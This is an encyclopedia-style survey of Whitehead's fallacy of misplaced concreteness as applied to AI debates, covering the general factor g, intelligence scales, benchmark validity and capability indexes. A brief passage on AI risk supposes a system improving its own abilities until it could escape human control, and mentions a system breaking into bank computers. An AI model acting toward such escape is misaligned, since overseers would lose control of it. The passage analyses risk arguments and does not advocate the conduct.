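# Whitehead's fallacy of misplaced concreteness in debates about AI and intelligence

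## What Whitehead meant by misplaced concreteness

The fallacy of misplaced concreteness is the error of mistaking an abstraction for the concrete reality it describes. An abstraction here is a description that keeps some features of a thing and leaves out the rest. The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947) named the error in *Science and the Modern World* (1925).

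The term appears in arguments about artificial intelligence because those arguments rely on abstractions, such as a single number for intelligence, a score on a set of test tasks, or a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent. Critics suspect that people who reason from such a number or model forget what it omits. Most critics use another name for this mistake or none, but a few use Whitehead's phrase. *Human consciousness in a cybernetic age* (2026), for instance, applies it to the idea that cognition is computation, a metaphor that many people now take for fact.

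### Simple location

Whitehead's example came from physics. Early Greek philosophers had asked what nature is made of, and seventeenth-century thinkers answered that it is made of matter, in a succession of instantaneous arrangements. The main forces, including gravitation, depended only on how matter was arranged at a given moment, so each arrangement determined the next. Whitehead thought this view rested on the assumption that matter has "simple location", which was so familiar that nobody defended it. A bit of matter has simple location if you can fully state where it is in space and time by giving the region it occupies and the period during which it occupies it, without mentioning any other region or period.

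Matter of this kind relates quite differently to space and to time. If you cut a block of iron in two, each piece contains half the iron, but if you divide an hour in two, the whole block exists in each half-hour. The whole block exists even at an instant with no duration, so on this picture the passage of time makes no difference to what matter is.

Whitehead denied that anything in immediate experience has this character, and used the hall where his audience was sitting as an example. People in a hall experience one volume. They can use geometry to divide it into smaller and smaller volumes, until they speak of points that have no volume. Nobody encounters a point, and the hall as a mere collection of points is "a construction of the logical imagination". The same is true of instants, since every moment anyone lives through has some duration.

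Whitehead went further and held that the parts of a space do not exist apart from one another, and that how one region appears from the standpoint of a second is part of what the second region is. This step is harder to accept. It depends on his wider philosophy, in which relations help to make things what they are, and he admitted that his explanation was circular, since it defined each region by the presence of the others in it. He proposed to resolve this by treating space-time as itself an abstraction from events. A reader can reject all of this and still accept the more modest observation that points and instants are products of analysis.

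If simple location is true, and the present arrangement of matter contains no reference to any other moment, then nothing anyone can observe now gives a reason to expect one future over another. Observing nature therefore cannot justify belief in the law of gravitation, and it cannot justify trust in memory either. David Hume made this problem of induction famous in the eighteenth century. Whitehead thought it followed so directly from simple location that he was surprised only that the world had waited so long for Hume to point it out.

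### Substance and quality

The other example starts from ordinary perception. We notice a body that is hard, blue, round and noisy. We never notice it apart from such qualities, yet we think of it as an underlying substance that has them. Whitehead did not object to this as a habit of daily thought. The difficulty came with theories of light and sound. Whether they treated light as a wave in an ether or a stream of tiny corpuscles, physicists found only matter in motion, both outside the observer and in the eye, the nerves and the brain, and nothing in their account was blue. Descartes and Locke therefore assigned shape, motion and (for Locke) mass to bodies, and colours, sounds and scents to the mind, which projected them outwards.

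Whitehead argued that if colours, scents and sounds exist only in the mind, then nature itself has none of them, and poets should praise the human mind instead of the rose for its scent or the nightingale for its song. He called this conception of nature "quite unbelievable" and blamed it on philosophers who mistook what physicists had set colour aside to calculate for a complete description of the world. A follower of Locke can reply that the division between qualities in objects and qualities in the mind has support besides physics. For example, the same basin of water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. Whitehead's diagnosis therefore applies only to people who conclude from physics alone that nature is colourless.

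### What Whitehead did not claim

Whitehead stated that seventeenth-century science was not "simply wrong", and he thought the work from Galileo to Newton had some claim to be the greatest single intellectual success in human history. A thinker can legitimately arrive at the idea of simply located bits of matter through what Whitehead called constructive abstraction. The error is to then mistake that abstraction for the most concrete account of what exists.

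Newton's first law is an example of what Whitehead considered a sound abstraction. According to the law, a body stays at rest or moves uniformly in a straight line unless a force acts on it. The law describes an ideally isolated system. No system is cut off from the rest of the universe, but the physicist needs only certain features of the system, such as its motion as a whole, to be independent of the details of what happens elsewhere. The system is isolated only with respect to those features. Whitehead doubted that finite minds could have any science without this kind of isolation.

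Whitehead wrote, "You cannot think without abstractions". A thinker who attends to a narrow group of them works with definite things and definite relations, and can logically deduce a great deal from them. Many of these deductions will be true if the group has not left out everything important. But the thinker also forms mental habits unfit for whatever the group excludes. Whitehead saw watching for this as the job of philosophy, which he called "the critic of abstractions".

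The French philosopher Henri Bergson had complained that the intellect distorts nature by "spatialising" it. Whitehead agreed that this happens but denied that it is unavoidable. He considered the mistake "accidental", though thinkers had shown a very general tendency to make it. This matters to anyone who borrows the term, because if every abstraction distorted, the charge would apply equally to all models.

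Four years later, in *Process and Reality*, Whitehead (1929) restated the fallacy as "neglecting the degree of abstraction involved" when someone considers a thing only so far as it exemplifies certain categories of thought. He now treated it as one of two main forms of overstatement, which he considered the chief error in philosophy. The other was excessive trust in deduction from premises that only seem certain, a habit philosophers had picked up from mathematics. The word "degree" changes the standard a little, from whether a description is abstract or concrete to how much it leaves out and whether its user keeps track of the omissions. Whitehead accordingly judged a philosophy by its "comparative avoidance" of the fallacy. He held that any scheme of categories is false if taken as one complex assertion, and that the same is true of the formulated principles of any science. He still thought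 that thinkers should argue boldly from such a scheme and then check their conclusions against the facts to which they ought to apply.

In a short passage of *Process and Reality*, Whitehead describes the opposite mistake, refusing to abstract from details. Tracking every molecule in a steel bar obscures simple patterns in the bar's motion, and focusing on individual peculiarities obscures simple patterns in how people behave. A few pages later, he finds misplaced concreteness in talk about the mind. Philosophers had treated "mere awareness", "mere emotion" and similar notions as if each could exist on its own. Whitehead called these notions the ghosts of the old "faculties", the separate mental powers that psychologists had already given up.

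### A three-part test

Whitehead left no procedure for detecting the fallacy, but the examples share a pattern. This reference's reading of them suggests three questions: what is the abstraction, what does it leave out, and which conclusion depends on what it leaves out? If no conclusion does, there is no fallacy, however much the description omits.

| The abstraction | What it leaves out | The conclusion that depends on the omission |
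|---|---|---|
| Matter with simple location | Relations to other places and times | Present facts give no ground for expecting future ones |
| Matter with only shape, mass and motion | Colour, sound, scent | Nature has no colour, sound or scent |
| A steel bar that moves as one body | The individual molecules | None, so long as the question is how the bar moves |

If the question in the last row were when the bar will crack, the bar's internal structure might decide the answer. Whether the fallacy occurs therefore depends on the inference someone draws, and the same abstraction can be harmless in one argument and misleading in another. This criterion is slightly stricter than the one in *Matter, Consciousness, and the Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness* by Griffin, who co-edited the corrected edition of Whitehead's 1929 book. Griffin says every form of the fallacy consists in assuming that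 an abstraction from a concrete reality is the totality. A person could make that assumption and, by luck, draw no faulty conclusion from it.

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, invokes Whitehead in a dispute about models of the brain. Artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells, can learn to label pictures correctly, and neuroscientists use them to explain how the primate visual system recognises objects. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta accepts this as a powerful simplification that works by attending to what brains and computers have in common, but objects when people go on to suggest that large language models may be conscious, or that such networks will explain consciousness. The abstraction here treats the brain as a computing system and leaves out its living, metabolising tissue. The view that consciousness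 could run on any suitable hardware depends on that tissue making no difference.

In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor replies to Chirimuuta that a free tourist map also departs from the truth but still gets the layout of the famous landmarks about right. Pointing out omissions settles little. Figdor argues that without explaining which of the omitted biological features matter for consciousness and why, Chirimuuta has merely equated whatever present networks lack with whatever consciousness needs.

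In the exchange beneath Figdor's commentary, Chirimuuta names some features of the brain that artificial networks omit. The units of an artificial network have no anatomy, although the brain's structure affects how it functions. Brains also learn by many processes besides the strengthening and weakening of connections. In biology generally, function depends on structure, as it does in a folded protein. These are good reasons to think that the omitted features matter for cognition. They do not show that any of them matters for consciousness, and Chirimuuta says that training in visual neuroscience gave little help with where to begin looking. Figdor remained unpersuaded that the laws of nature rule out a conscious computer. Whitehead's charge applies to anyone who infers that biology is irrelevant because a successful model ignores it, but it does not support the claim that biology is required.

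### Reification, constructs and some neighbouring errors

Other writers make much the same accusation using the word "reification", which means treating an abstract idea as if it were a thing. People often use it as a synonym for misplaced concreteness. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017), a paper on the limits of computing machines, quotes Whitehead and offers "reification" as another name for the same mistake. (Marxists use the word more narrowly, for social relations that come to look like properties of people or goods.) The biologist Stephen Jay Gould used the word to criticize IQ, while Burden, a researcher on AI evaluation, has defended reifying constructs. In a post on an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, The New Atlantis applied "false reification" to the belief that intelligence is a single bounded thing. *Why intelligence isn't a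 thing* makes a related complaint in everyday terms, that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do.

Whitehead's fallacy resembles three better-known ideas. Alfred Korzybski's slogan that the map is not the territory warns against confusing any representation with its object. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) uses it to criticize those who think of people as machines. Whitehead is more specific about what a description omits and what goes wrong when someone forgets the omission. Gilbert Ryle's category mistake assigns a thing to a kind to which it cannot belong, as when a newcomer to cricket asks which player supplies the team spirit. Whitehead's fallacy doesn't require that error, since a physicist can classify matter correctly and still leave something out. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, whereas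 misplaced concreteness can occur when someone merely misreads the measure. Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, reports a case of such misreading where no one is pursuing a target. Some researchers record the brain activity of therapist and patient together and take synchrony between the two as a sign that therapy is working. Nicolás Hinrichs warns them against accepting that simple metric as the answer and skipping the harder question of what happened in the session at that moment.

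Psychologists call a quantity such as therapeutic success a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and researchers infer it from what they can observe. Intelligence is the usual example. An examiner sees a person's answers to questions and infers how intelligent the person is. Someone commits the fallacy by treating the inferred quantity as a thing inside the person or machine that produces the answers, when the answers are the only evidence for that thing. Positing a construct is not itself a fallacy, any more than positing an isolated system is.

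## Intelligence treated as a single quantity

Psychologists argued over whether intelligence is a single quantity long before anyone asked this about machines. Their dispute centres on the general factor, or g, which Charles Spearman proposed at the start of the twentieth century. Spearman saw that pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. He suggested that a grade in English is the sum of a general factor common to every subject, a specific factor for English, and chance. A grade in mathematics would contain the same general factor but a different specific one, so only the general factor would explain why the two grades are correlated.

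### How factor analysis yields g

If g alone connects English and mathematics grades, then among pupils with the same g, those with higher grades in one subject should not tend to have higher grades in the other. This was nearly true in Spearman's own data, but not in larger and more varied data sets. Thurstone and other psychologists responded by allowing several factors. Later researchers looked for factors behind those factors until they reached a single one, which they still called g.

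Factor analysis, the technique behind all these versions, starts from a table of correlations between every pair of tests. It then searches for a weighted sum of the scores that correlates as well as possible with all of them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), applies it to ten features of different car models. Two factors describe 83% of the variance among the models. The leading factor rises with price, length, weight and engine size and falls with fuel economy, so it roughly measures a car's size. It summarises the measurements without explaining why long cars also tend to be heavy.

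Scores on mental tests almost always correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. When every correlation in a table of test scores is positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor that correlates positively with every test. This factor need not describe much of the variance, but it usually does. Shalizi generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. On real intelligence tests, g typically describes around a third. Once we know that test scores correlate positively, the appearance of a general factor is no further evidence of a general ability.

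### A general factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice in 1916 to show that correlations between test scores can arise without any general ability. In a simple version of his argument, the mind contains a large number N of independent abilities, all varying equally between people. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. About half of the N/2 abilities in one test also belong to any other test, so two tests share about N/4. The correlation between them is the shared variance divided by the variance of one test, which is (N/4)/(N/2) = 0.5. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if the tests draw on different fractions of the abilities, the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two fractions. For example, fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 give an expected correlation of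 0.4.

If ten tests each use half the abilities, every test correlates at about 0.5 with the other nine. The first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of the total variance. (A factor model, which excludes the variance unique to each test, gives 50%.) That is more than g usually accounts for in real data, even though only about one ability in a thousand is used in all ten tests.

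Shalizi ran a less tidy version with 11 tests, the number in one widely used IQ battery. The tests drew unequal numbers of abilities from a common pool of 500, and each also used abilities that no other test used, for a total of 2,766. Among 1,000 simulated people, one factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical check for having only one factor. Across a thousand repetitions with new random draws, one factor described an average of 29% of the variance. This average is lower than the figure in the ten-test example because the unshared abilities weaken the correlations between tests.

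General ability still exists in one sense under these models. In the simple example, the sum of a person's ten scores correlates at about 0.95 with the sum of all that person's abilities. That second sum is a fact about the person, so "myth" is too strong a word for what the leading factor measures. But the models contain no single cause of the scores. If g were such a cause, raising it would raise every score, whereas in these models training one ability out of thousands would barely change the total. Thomson himself suggested in 1950 that the dispute would end if everyone accepted factors as statistical coefficients, like a cost-of-living index, and allowed that g might still matter in people's lives. According to Tredoux, he dropped the concession from the next edition of his book.

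Tredoux thinks Thomson replaced one reification with many. He argues that each of Thomson's hypothetical abilities is already a small piece of general ability, because any of them can in principle add to the score on any test item. This describes the model fairly, but a g made of thousands of independent pieces is still not a single cause. His stronger objection is that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, and something has to divide up the work and combine the partial results. Thomson's model only adds up independent contributions, so it has no part that could do this, and whatever does it might be general.

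Shalizi doesn't offer the model as a serious account of thought, and notes that its simulated tests pass a single-factor check that real intelligence tests fail. He compares factor analysis to a watch stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon, though it may well be.

### Gould's charge and the psychologists' answers

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Gould accused the founders of mental testing and their successors of reifying intelligence and of ranking people by it, forcing complex variation onto one ascending scale. Elsewhere, in words quoted in The New Atlantis, he described the view he opposed as belief in "an immutable thing in the head".

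The popular press admired Gould's book, but most reviewers in scientific journals did not. Davis (1983) surveyed both groups in *Neo-Lysenkoism, IQ, and the press* and sided firmly with the scientists. One of them, the psychologist Franz Samelson, complained that Gould never said what a proper, unreified conception of intelligence would be. In 1982 Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, published the longest reply. According to Davis, he rejected Gould's technical arguments in detail and cited research in which IQ correlated strongly with speed on simple reaction-time tasks. That correlation makes it harder to dismiss IQ as a by-product of how psychologists write test questions, but it does not establish a single cause, because reaction tasks might draw on some of the same abilities as the tests.

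Defenders of g also point out that it is heritable. Shalizi replies that height and blood levels of certain fats are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, but nobody takes that sum for a real trait.

Jensen's later writings contain a better answer to Gould. In 1998 he wrote that g reflects differences between people in how well their brains carry out certain operations, but "is not these operations themselves". In 2002 he added that a psychologist could study intelligence in one person but could never have discovered g that way, since g consists of differences between people. In 2006 the psychologists Borsboom and Dolan quoted both passages in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* to argue against Kanazawa, who had proposed that g evolved as a mechanism for solving unfamiliar problems, such as how to cross a river in flood.

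Borsboom and Dolan illustrate Kanazawa's error with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help cause differences in health, athletic ability and survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician could infer a hidden common factor from these outcomes, just as psychologists infer g from test scores. The factor would be real, but it would be a mistake to look for a birth-weight mechanism at work inside each adult. In the same way, evidence that people differ along one dimension is not evidence of one process in each person's head. Borsboom and Dolan call Kanazawa's mistake a reification, agreeing with Gould on this point. But the charge fits Kanazawa much better than Jensen, who had explicitly denied that g was a thing in the head. Borsboom and Dolan also thought that nobody yet had a clear idea why the positive manifold exists.

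### Objections to a scale that includes machines

Kevin Kelly extended the complaint to AI. The New Atlantis quotes him as arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence. Zoologists have found great differences in how these animals think but no single measure for ranking them. Kelly's argument does not depend on Whitehead's term or on "reification".

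Kelly also predicted that AI systems would not have general-purpose minds, and The New Atlantis inferred that, if he was right, a commitment to general intelligence would hold AI research back. That commitment has not obviously held research back. Companies now sell language models that converse on almost any subject and write complex code, and AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Whether or not these systems have general-purpose minds, their builders did not have to give up the goal of generality to make them.

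The philosopher Tim Crane reaches Kelly's conclusion through a different approach, which he calls "deflationary", and he uses neither of the usual names for the fallacy. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), Crane says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, and the judgement depends on context. Someone who is poor at mathematics may have a sharp sense of what other people feel, which we also call intelligence. On this view, treating IQ tests as the measure of intelligence is a narrow stipulation. Crane concludes that no scale of intelligence runs from bacteria up to philosophers, so there can be no superintelligence and no singularity, the point at which self-improving machines are supposed to far surpass humans.

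The last step does not follow. "Good at chess" is an evaluative phrase, yet players' results are enough to rank them. Crane accepts that there are real questions about people's cognitive capacities, and someone worried about AI can state the worry in terms of those capacities without using the word "intelligence".

Matthew Segall does invoke Whitehead, but in his talk *Human consciousness in a cybernetic age* he objects to equating thought with computation, not to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He would presumably object just as much if intelligence were given many dimensions. Segall borrows an image from Hegel, who compared one kind of thinking to a loom that weaves thread already spun. Language models, Segall argues, likewise recombine the traces of human thought. Unlike living thinkers, who change as they think, he sees the models as unchanged by what they produce, because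 developers freeze their internal numbers after training.

Under the previous section's test, drawn from Whitehead's examples, the charge has force against someone who infers from a model's fluent writing that it thinks as people do, but little force against a forecast of what such systems will be able to do. Segall denies that they can create anything, but AI systems have already helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, according to Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review. If recombining existing material can produce results like these, the image of a loom weaving old thread sets no obvious limit on what AI systems can produce.

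### Superiority without a scale

Kelly's conclusion that nothing can be smarter than us does not follow from the premise that there is no single scale of intelligence. Suppose three systems are scored on two abilities. System A scores (3, 5) and system B scores (5, 3), so each is better at one ability and neither is better overall. System C scores (6, 6), so it is better than A and B at both abilities. Ranking C above the others requires only an order within each ability, not a common scale.

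Adding the scores up produces a single number, but for A and B the result depends on how much each ability counts:

| System | Scores | Total if the first ability counts 60% | Total if the first ability counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 5) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| B | (5, 3) | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| C | (6, 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

B scores higher than A under the first weighting and lower under the second, while C scores highest under any weighting. Rankings can also depend on the weights in more ambitious formulas. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as Υ(π) = Σ wV, where V is how well the agent does in one environment, w is the weight given to that environment, and the sum runs over all environments. If each of two agents does better than the other in some environments, the weights can decide which counts as more intelligent.

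*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses this formula as an example of what it calls intelligence realism, the view that intelligence is one universal capacity, measurable in any system. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and setting. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. The two views are ends of a spectrum, and many researchers fall between them.

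A strict pluralist would reject even the comparison with system C, because it assumes that different systems have the same abilities in different amounts. Pluralists doubt, for instance, that a language model that produces correct sums is doing arithmetic in the sense that a person is. For many practical questions this doesn't matter. If a program and a security team are looking for the same flaw in a network, we can see who finds it first without deciding whether they share an ability. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that if every well-adapted creature counts as intelligent, the word stops explaining anything, and that a pluralist would do better to ask about relations between systems, such as how dangerous one is to another. So pluralism changes how we describe the risk from AI but doesn't remove it.

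### Uneven abilities

The example of system C is less helpful for understanding actual AI systems, whose abilities are very uneven. Mitchell reports that in 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Newer models may not make this mistake, but Mitchell's broader point is that skill at one task, which in people is often a good guide to skill at similar tasks, is a much poorer guide in AI systems.

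Beating human experts on every ability gets harder as the list of abilities grows. If a system has a 90% chance of beating them on any one ability, and the chances are independent, it has only a 12% chance of beating them on all of twenty. Strong correlations between abilities would raise that figure. In people, abilities are positively correlated, an established finding called the positive manifold. If the same were true among machines, a system would be more likely to beat experts on every ability.

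A system can be dangerous without being better than people at everything. If a system scores (9, 2) on two abilities and a person scores (4, 5), neither outranks the other. But if breaking into a bank's computers takes only the first ability, the system's weakness in the second won't prevent the break-in. If it takes both, that weakness may be enough to stop it. Assessing the danger therefore means working out which abilities each particular harm requires.

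### Which arguments need a quantity that grows

Of the arguments for AI risk, the intelligence explosion seems to depend most on a single quantity. It supposes that an AI system good enough at designing AI systems would build a better designer, which would build a better one still, with each round perhaps quicker than the last. Skill at AI research must carry over from one round to the next and increase, but this skill is much narrower than general intelligence, so Kelly's row of animals is no objection to the argument.

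AI research requires several abilities, and the slowest to improve can hold back the rest. If programming takes half of a research team's time and machines make it instantaneous, the team works only twice as fast. A forecaster who plots "intelligence" as one rising line leaves out this bottleneck, and a prediction of runaway progress made this way depends on the omission. Misplaced concreteness is a strong objection to such a forecast. Forecasters can correct the error by measuring how quickly each part of the work is speeding up.

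Evidence that many abilities improve together would help the forecaster's case. Larger models trained on more data have tended to do better on a wide range of tasks. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists take this as a sign that the models are converging on a universal form of intelligence, while pluralists reply that developers have become good at optimising for tests they chose themselves. The birth-weight example suggests a reading that requires neither view. The amount of training a model receives could be a common cause of the differences between models on many tests, even if no single model contains a general-intelligence mechanism. Such a common cause would be enough for the explosion argument, provided that AI systems could keep increasing it.

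The argument usually goes on to infer that a system skilled at AI research would also become superior in persuasion, strategy and everything else that might let it escape human control. This inference doesn't necessarily require a general factor of intelligence. Without one, a brilliant researcher might be hopeless at the rest, but a system that excelled at AI research could use that skill to improve its weak abilities one after another. Broad superiority would then come from many separate improvements, and how soon it arrived would depend on how hard each ability was to improve.

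## Benchmark scores treated as capabilities

Researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a 2021 definition by Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark is a combination of datasets and a metric that people conceive of "as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities". The data and the metric are enough to produce a score, but linking that score to an ability requires interpretation, and most critics find the error in this step.

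### From answers to general intelligence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics problems and 800 of its answers match the key. The score of 80% describes those answers. If the developer then says that the model is good at mathematical reasoning, the claim extends to problems that were not in the test. If a journalist adds that AI is therefore closer to general intelligence, the claim extends to abilities unrelated to mathematics. The score omits which problems the model got wrong, the label "mathematical reasoning" omits that every problem had a checkable answer, and the claim about general intelligence omits that the benchmark did not test other abilities.

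Sometimes the score itself is misleading. A model may answer test questions from memory if they were in its training data. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They also cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the company's team used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. These cases fall under cheating and Goodhart's law rather than misplaced concreteness.

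Academic critics concentrate on the inference from a score to a named ability. They usually call the problem a lack of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. "Mathematical ability", for example, can mean different things. A software engineer may want to know whether a model will calculate correctly in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its methods resemble a person's. Branford and Kraft, following Wallach and colleagues, say that test designers should first choose one definition for one purpose and then check the test against it.

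Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in 2025. By Branford and Kraft's account, more than half rested on a contested definition of the ability being tested or on no definition, and the designers of slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that their test measured that ability. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which is too strong, because an unvalidated test may still be a good one. But anyone who uses such a test to show that a model can reason is assuming that it measures reasoning, which its designers haven't shown.

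Raji and colleagues, among others, also criticized the further step to general intelligence, questioning the preference for benchmarks that researchers believe indicate progress towards general-purpose ability. A recent target of this criticism is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many disciplines. Its creators wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and cutting-edge scientific knowledge. Branford and Kraft cite this as overselling. The first half of the claim is quite modest, but the benchmark's title suggests a much larger conclusion.

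### The comparison with IQ tests

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that benchmark designers face problems familiar from the history of IQ testing. In both fields, researchers decide which tasks matter, make them standard, count successes and sometimes weight the tasks to produce an overall ranking. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, for instance, designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and a designer with another purpose might have chosen other tasks.

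Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think value judgements enter here because intelligence, like "open-minded" and "healthy", is a "thick" concept, meaning it both describes and praises. People who disagree about which abilities deserve praise will disagree about what belongs in an intelligence test. Some psychologists have tried to avoid the dispute by studying only g, which they can define statistically. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only what all mental tasks share. It does not help a researcher decide where a narrower ability such as working memory begins and ends, and most benchmarks are about narrower abilities.

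A test score can be accurate even though the choice of what to test reflects values. An examiner who tests drivers only on motorways has decided that motorways matter, but the pass rate is still a fact. The mistake is to forget that choice and call the result "driving ability". Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem. Kraft and colleagues examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. A high score on these shows knowledge of some parts of the world, and a company that plans to use the model elsewhere needs to know which parts the questions cover.

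### Burden's defence of reification

Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the most direct reply to the charge. It cites Whitehead and treats the "fallacy of reification" as another name for misplaced concreteness. Burden points out that scientists reify constructs all the time. They say gravity pulls objects down, and they mark a point on an object as its centre of mass. Nobody can observe gravity itself, only the movements it explains. Some reifications are better than others, and Burden gives "Mother Nature abhors a vacuum" as an example of a poor one.

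Burden's criterion is that researchers should share an understanding of what the construct means and have a valid measure of it. The broad requirement is construct validity, and Burden gives special weight to one component of it, predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. A test can have high predictive validity but low construct validity overall. For example, a reading comprehension test with a time limit so tight that it mostly measures reading speed is a poor measure of comprehension, but it might still predict students' grades rather well.

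A measure can also be valid for one population but not another. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores nothing, at least partly because it cannot read or write, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Burden calls this a failure of external validity, since the results do not carry over to a kind of subject the test was not designed for. Exams may instead overstate a language model's abilities, since a high score is a poorer sign of broad competence in a model than in a person.

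Burden therefore wants evaluators to report capabilities instead of raw performance. A model that solves 95% of small mazes and 20% of large ones would score 80% on a test in which 80% of the mazes are small, but 57.5% on a test in which half are small. The largest maze that it can reliably solve would be the same in both cases, and reporting that size would give a user more information about a maze that was not in the test. To report capabilities this way, evaluators have to know what makes a task difficult, which is easier for mazes than for reasoning.

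This disagrees with Whitehead less than it seems to, since he also held that nobody can think without abstractions. Burden uses "reify" to mean creating a construct, partly to remove the stigma from the word, and still warns against confusing a construct with the thing it represents. He agrees with the critics that current evaluation methods are inadequate, and adds a way to tell good constructs from bad ones.

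Predictive validity has two limits as a criterion. First, a score predicts some outcomes better than others, and an evaluator still has to decide which outcomes matter, which involves the value judgements that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe. Second, predictive validity justifies using a score to make forecasts, but it does not show that the score corresponds to a single cause within the system. In Thomson's model, total scores would predict performance on new tests very well even though they reflect many independent abilities.

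### A general factor among language models

The step to general intelligence would be more plausible if models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested this with more than 4,000 models that their developers had submitted to a public leaderboard by March 2025. They used the models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks to compare several hypotheses about how the abilities behind the answers are organised.

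The hypothesis that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability fit the data poorly, scoring 0.31 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. A model with a single general factor scored 0.70. Hardy and colleagues preferred a model with a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark, which scored 0.80. By convention a good fit is at least 0.95, though they argue that such thresholds come from much smaller studies.

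Some benchmarks measure little apart from the general factor, which is a better indication of its strength. The table gives the reliability of each benchmark's own factor before and after Hardy and colleagues separated out the general factor. Reliability is how consistently the questions measure a factor, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Reliability on its own | Reliability without the general factor |
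|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH (hardest level) | Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | Informal reasoning in several steps | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Most of what MMLU-Pro and BBH measured consistently was therefore common to all six benchmarks. A rise in the BBH score probably reflects a general improvement, even if a developer reads it as an improvement in reasoning specifically. More of what the instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks measured was specific to each.

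The general factor rose steadily with model size, which fits the earlier suggestion that the scale of training is a common cause of the differences between models. But once Hardy and colleagues controlled for the general factor, some training practices associated with better instruction following were also associated with worse results on MuSR.

The sample limits these findings because it contains no closed commercial models and nothing from the past year and a half, and many of its entries are variants of the same few base models. Hardy and colleagues also prefer a kind of statistical model that is known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and nobody has checked whether it does the same for language models. They warn that readers could misinterpret the factors "as definitive constructs of intelligence", which amounts to a warning against reification.

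Their results are also a reason not to read much into small differences at the top of a leaderboard. When they ranked the models by the general factor instead of the published average, only one model in the top 1% stayed there. The broader order changed much less.

### Epoch's index and Epoch's own work

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164. A company choosing a model to write code would pick the wrong one if it relied on the overall index. Even the overall gap may mean little, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, the same score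 Lee reports for Astra.

Epoch has also checked how well such scores predict models' performance on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The index had put the two models close together, so in this case it was a good guide to how they would compare.

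However, a high score on the index does not mean that a model can do the work. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees. The index compares models with one another but does not measure how far the best of them fall short of what an employer expects.

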